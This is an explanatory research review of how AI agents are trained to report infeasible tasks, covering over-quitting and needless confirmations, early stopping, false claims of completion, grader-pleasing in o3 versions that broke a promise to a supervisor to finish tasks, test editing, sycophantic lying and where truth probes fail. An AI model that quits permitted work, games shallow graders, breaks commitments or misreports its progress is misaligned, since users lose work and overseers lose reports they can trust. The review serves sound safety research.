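Across all 12 models, the detailed instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The average drop in helpfulness is so small partly because most of the open models rarely quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, so the gain still outweighs the loss.

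The helpfulness score is a poor measure of how much work the agents completed, though. Claude Sonnet 4 quit almost three-quarters of the scenarios, yet its score barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4 without the option to quit scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness. But every scenario had a risk built in, so the experiment can't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon safe, solvable work.

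GPT-5's results are the most relevant to abort rewards. With the bare option, it quit one scenario out of 144, while GPT-4o quit 43. GPT-5 should have quit often if being rewarded for admitting failure had made it generally prone to quitting. It also had less reason to quit, because its safety score without the option was 1.78, compared with about 1 or less for every other model. This is good evidence against a strong general tendency to quit, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one that appears only when a task looks impossible.

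An agent can also become more restrained without becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused harmless ones less often. But those tests used sensitive requests, so they don't show how often Astra wrongly calls an ordinary task infeasible.

### Unnecessary confirmations

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes asked for confirmation it didn't need. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "confirmation hacking" and define it as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. They used GPT-5 to label real ChatGPT conversations and estimated how often it occurred per 100,000 responses.

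| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Needless confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 256.0 | 259.1 |

Williams and colleagues found that needless questions were rare and became rarer, while false claims of completion hardly changed. By GPT-5.4, false claims were about 15 times as common as needless questions. The figures exclude Codex, so coding agents might behave differently. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied as much during one model's deployment as between successive models, possibly because of changes to the system prompt. The fall in needless questions may therefore have causes other than training.

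An abort reward could encourage needless questions if its grader counted any message handing the task back to the user as an honest report. There is no evidence that this happened in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI does not attribute the behaviour to an abort reward.

Discouraging needless questions may also discourage useful ones. This may be why GPT-5.4 is less likely to seek missing context in health conversations. OpenAI says the next model, GPT-5.5, asks for less guidance and keeps working until the task is done. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.5 sometimes ignored limits users had set, or started making changes when they had only asked a question.

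OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy on when to ask the user before taking high-risk actions on a computer. Developers can adjust the policy for their own products. Evaluators can check each question against the policy instead of guessing what the user would have wanted.

### Laziness and early stopping

Agents can stop too soon without any reward for doing so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes "agentic laziness", in which models stop working prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. During reinforcement learning, agents increasingly ran into the limit on how much text they can process in one session. Anthropic therefore trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the limit it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up when it was near the limit and keep working when it had plenty left. Anthropic says that this and other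 measures effectively limited laziness, but gives no figures.

The description covers both giving up and cutting corners, so it doesn't show how often agents falsely reported that a task was infeasible. Anthropic doesn't mention a reward for aborting as a cause. Haiku 4.5 has also shown the opposite fault. In the earlier experiment with faulty repair tasks, it often kept going until its steps ran out.

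*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a post by Yuqian Fu, gives one practitioner's observations from training large agents, without counts or a controlled comparison. Fu describes agents that guessed, in their private reasoning, which tests the evaluation was likely to run. They then wrote a few easy tests of their own and declared the task finished as soon as these passed, leaving the real requirement unmet. Fu saw something similar in office work, where agents quickly handed over barely adequate documents although they could have done much better.

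The agent guesses that the grader is shallow and does just enough to satisfy it. Fu distinguishes this from ordinary test gaming, in which an agent rewrites tests or copies in the expected answers. Fu compares the agent's behaviour to a result from MONA, a Google DeepMind project, in which an agent had to write its own test before writing a program. That agent checked only that an empty list produced an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed this test but failed most of the hidden ones.

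If Fu's explanation is right, a grader that looks shallow is enough to make agents stop early, even without a reward for aborting. Agents might learn to stop early even if they have no beliefs about the grader. Suppose a quick, partial job passes a shallow check 80% of the time, while a thorough job passes 70% of the time because the agent sometimes runs out of space before finishing. Reinforcement learning would then favour the quick job.

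Fu says that forcing the agent to continue in a loop, or giving it better examples to imitate, helps a lot, but that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models. The loop's success suggests that agents often stop when they could still improve their work. It doesn't show why they stop, and Fu acknowledges that the cause is still unclear.

An abort reward could give the agent an honest alternative to claiming success on an infeasible task, but it wouldn't fix a shallow grader. A partial solution to a feasible task would still earn the full reward if it passed the check, so the trainer would need more thorough hidden tests.

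### Whether solvable tasks keep quitting in check

The usual answer to the concern that agents will quit too readily is to include plenty of solvable tasks in training and give no reward for false aborts. Suppose an agent attempts a solvable task eight times, succeeding four times, failing three times and falsely aborting once. The abort scores 0, below the average of 0.5, so training makes aborting less likely. This works well when the agent often succeeds, but false aborts can still spread, as the payoff ceiling and base-rate example in the theory section show.

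The protection disappears on the hardest tasks. If the agent aborts one attempt and the other seven fail, all eight score 0 and nothing discourages the abort. Frequent aborts may then leave the agent fewer successes to learn from. If each genuine attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains at least one success about 34% of the time. If half of the attempts are aborts, this falls to about 19%.

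A penalty for false aborts would discourage quitting even on tasks where every attempt fails. But the trainer would have to be sure the task is feasible, and faulty tasks are especially common among those an agent never solves. Penalising a correct report on a faulty task would teach the agent to hide the problem.

It is less clear whether training on solvable coding tasks would prevent agents from quitting too soon in other kinds of work. The agent might carry over its readiness to stop but not its judgement about when to stop. For example, if trainers often create infeasible tasks by cutting off the network, a connection error is a good reason to abort in training, but on a travel website the same error might disappear on the second try. An agent that had never practised on solvable travel bookings could give up too soon there, even if it almost never did so in coding. In the experiments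 on abstention, a penalty for false refusals nearly eliminated them in math but did not stop them from rising in some other subjects.

Commercial agents usually have some protection against giving up too readily outside coding, because developers also train them to complete many other kinds of task. The risk is probably greatest in unusual work that their training doesn't cover. A trainer could reduce it by adding solvable tasks from several domains with obstacles that look serious but aren't, such as a service that fails once and then recovers. An agent that gave up at the first error would get no reward on these tasks.

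## Tests of whether a model learned honesty or learned to please its grader

An honest agent and a reward-seeking one make the same reports when reports earn a reward, but researchers can look for the difference in two ways. They can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes, or they can examine its internal activity for signs of what it believes is true.

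### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test is to tell the model in the prompt what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but included metadata in the prompt describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. However, capable models can recognise such tests. When a prompt set the grader's preferred coding style against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Another model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this, so it looked loyal to users while trying to please the grader.

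Højmark and colleagues trained the belief into the model's weights so that the model would be less likely to recognise it as part of a test. For each party in a conflict, they fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 documents written by a language model, such as invented news articles, academic papers and company memos. The documents describe what the party rewards or prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model being tested might imitate that behaviour.

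Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show what motivates it. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and began using comprehensions.

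The final method therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the users, and close to zero for one that ignores both.

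### How o3's honesty came to depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from one reinforcement learning run. None had gone through safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when two of those other parties conflicted, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some other tests.

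Another set of documents described something much closer to an abort reward. In these documents, a constraint blocked the task, and agents earned their reward either by secretly violating it or by honestly admitting failure. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completion by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the agent had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the agent broke this promise in order to finish the task.

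| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | About 68 |

When both versions of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the later one kept its promise more often, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task completed. The result under the opposite belief suggests that training had mostly made o3's honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. An evaluator who tested only the first belief would have missed this and concluded that training had made o3 more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

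Before this fine-tuning, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that completion was rewarded. The early version broke its promise much less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, regardless of who was supposed to want it.

In one run the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped, so it made the promise and broke it.

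### How reliable the method is

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other coding tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful.

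They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general. If an abort reward keeps an agent from learning to cheat, it might also limit this side effect, but nobody seems to have tested that.

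A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because a model might show no gap if it did not recall the new belief during the task. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before models acted on the new beliefs reliably. The fine-tuning might also have had other effects, which they did not check for broadly. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates stayed within four points of one another, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. The evidence that reward seeking grows during training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short tasks.

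### What the method could show about abort rewards

The o3 experiment did not test an abort reward, but it could be adapted to do so. Researchers would train two coding agents, identical except that only one receives an abort reward, and make two copies of each. They would teach one copy of each agent that graders reward infeasibility reports while developers want the task completed by any means, and the other that graders reward completion while developers want honest reports. These are the predictions for the agent trained with an abort reward.

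| Lesson learned | Infeasible coding tasks | Infeasible tasks outside coding | Solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad honesty | Both copies report | Both copies report | Both keep working |
| General readiness to quit | Both copies report | Both copies stop | Both sometimes give up |
| Coding-only habit | Both copies report | Both behave as they did before the abort training | Both keep working |
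| Catering to the grader | Only the copy that believes reports pay reports reliably | The same, if it thinks the belief applies there | The copy that believes reports pay may give up more often |

The belief change separates only the last row from the others, so researchers would still need to count false aborts to detect a readiness to quit. An agent that learned to obey its developers would show the opposite of the last row, reporting only when it believed developers wanted reports. Obeying developers would be better than catering to the grader, but the agent's honesty would still depend on what someone else wanted.

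Researchers would need to compare against the agent trained without an abort reward, because the grader gap grew in o3 even though OpenAI describes no such reward in o3's training. A third copy of each agent, fine-tuned on unrelated documents, would show how much fine-tuning on documents about honest failure changes behaviour by itself.

The documents would also have to describe graders outside coding. If they covered only coding graders, an agent that tries to please graders might ignore the documents when booking travel, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it had learned a habit limited to coding. The number of runs also matters, because with 300 per copy, about as many as in the o3 honesty test, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between copies.

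A similar experiment could test Fu's idea that agents stop early because they guess that the grader is shallow. One copy of the model would learn that graders run thorough hidden tests, and the other would learn that they run only a few easy ones.

### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as true and false statements. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total shows how far a statement's activations lie along it.

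In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

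Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They mostly failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- Sycophantic lies. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer when a user who claimed to be an expert preferred a different one.
- Expectation-inverted lies. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

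A probe trained on all the kinds of statements and lies together did well on each of them. The model therefore has directions that distinguish truth from falsehood across all these settings, but training a probe on one setting may not find them. Ying and colleagues then removed the shared directions from the activations and found others that worked almost only in a single setting. They conclude that the model has both general and setting-specific directions for truth.

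Sycophantic lying is the closest of these to pleasing a grader, since in both cases the model says what someone else wants to hear. Chat training seems to have made it less like the other kinds. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on ordinary falsehoods might therefore miss a false report that an agent makes to please its grader.

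A truth probe also can't show why an agent made a true report. If a package is missing, the agent can believe its report whether it wants to inform the user or collect the reward. The probe is more useful when the agent says something false, such as that a solvable task is infeasible, because it may show whether the agent made an honest mistake.

### Predicting where a probe will work

The similarity between two probes' directions predicts almost exactly how well one will work in the other's setting. For probes with weights a and b, Ying and colleagues calculate

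similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The ordinary measure, cosine similarity, leaves Σ out and treats every direction as equally important. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, each activation list has 8,192 numbers but effectively varies in fewer than 100 directions.

For example, suppose there are only two activations and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary similarity is −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But if the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted similarity is about 0.998. The probes' weights differ only on the activation that hardly changes, so the probes rank statements in nearly the same order.

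The adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Researchers still need labelled examples from the new setting to train the second probe. The measure also predicts only whether a probe will work elsewhere. A probe for infeasible tasks might work equally well in coding and travel booking even if the agent reports the problem only in coding.

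### Knowledge that remains after honesty is lost

In experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, some models learned to bluff that a logical goal followed from the given facts. The researchers trained a probe on the original model to detect whether the goal followed, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier problems. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so these models' activations still encoded whether the goal followed.

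However, the probe's original cutoff, which treated a score above 0 as meaning that the goal followed, no longer worked. In the bluffing models, problems where the goal did not follow had average scores between 2 and 13, and problems where it did had averages between 22 and 27. The two groups remained separate, but the cutoff misclassified between 55% and 98% of the problems on which the models should have admitted that the goal didn't follow. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers were nearly always honest, so the probe may have learned to detect a mix of what was true and what the model was about to answer.

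A developer who used such a probe on a coding agent would therefore have to recheck the cutoff after training, using tasks known to be feasible or infeasible. The probe may also need to be specific to the task. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which probes for a particular coding task still distinguished rigged code from honest code after reinforcement learning, while general deception probes did much worse.

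*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in question answering. Supervised fine-tuning on factual questions made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less likely to admit ignorance, but probes trained on the original model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Honesty also recovered substantially after only 60 steps of additional training, which suggests that the model had stopped expressing its uncertainty but could still recognise unanswerable questions.

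Some of that recovery may have come from the model refusing more readily. On questions with false premises, this kind of honesty training raised the model's F1 score from 57% to 69%. If half the questions were unanswerable, a model that refused every question would score about 67%. The gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23 to 21 percentage points, so it had become no better at telling them apart.

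Shi and colleagues also developed a more targeted repair. In the layers that fine-tuning had disturbed most, they selected neurons that mattered for honesty but not for the new task, and reset them to their original values with small corrections. This recovered about a third of the lost honesty across several models and tasks. In the Llama model, the difference between the two refusal rates rose from 14 to 36 points on questions about things that don't exist, but fell from 23 to 18 on questions with false premises. Its accuracy on the fine-tuning task hardly changed.

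If coding agents also keep the ability to recognise infeasible tasks, an abort reward may mainly teach them to report what they already detect. This explanation fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised unavailable tools but still presented unverified work as complete. But Shi and colleagues' experiments did not involve code or reinforcement learning.

### From a readable signal to behaviour

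A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether a model uses the truth directions that probes find, Ying and colleagues adjusted the activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different directions as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Adjusting along directions specific to one setting raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while adjusting along a shared direction lowered it by about 7%. The shared direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model but not for making it more truthful. However, the test covered only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions.

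Changing a signal and seeing the behaviour change as expected gives stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training environments differently from others. When Anthropic steered the model against its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A similar intervention on an agent trained with an abort reward could test whether its reports depend on its representation of the grader. If suppressing that representation stopped the agent from reporting infeasible tasks but left its other skills intact, the agent would probably have been reporting them to please the grader.

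Probes could also help explain an agent's mistakes outside coding. Researchers could train a probe to recognise infeasible tasks and check it on labelled examples from each kind of work. Suppose the agent then aborted a solvable travel booking. If the probe scored the booking as infeasible, the agent may have misjudged the task. If the probe scored it as feasible, the agent may have been too ready to quit or may have expected a reward for reporting it as infeasible. Changing the agent's beliefs about the grader could help show which.
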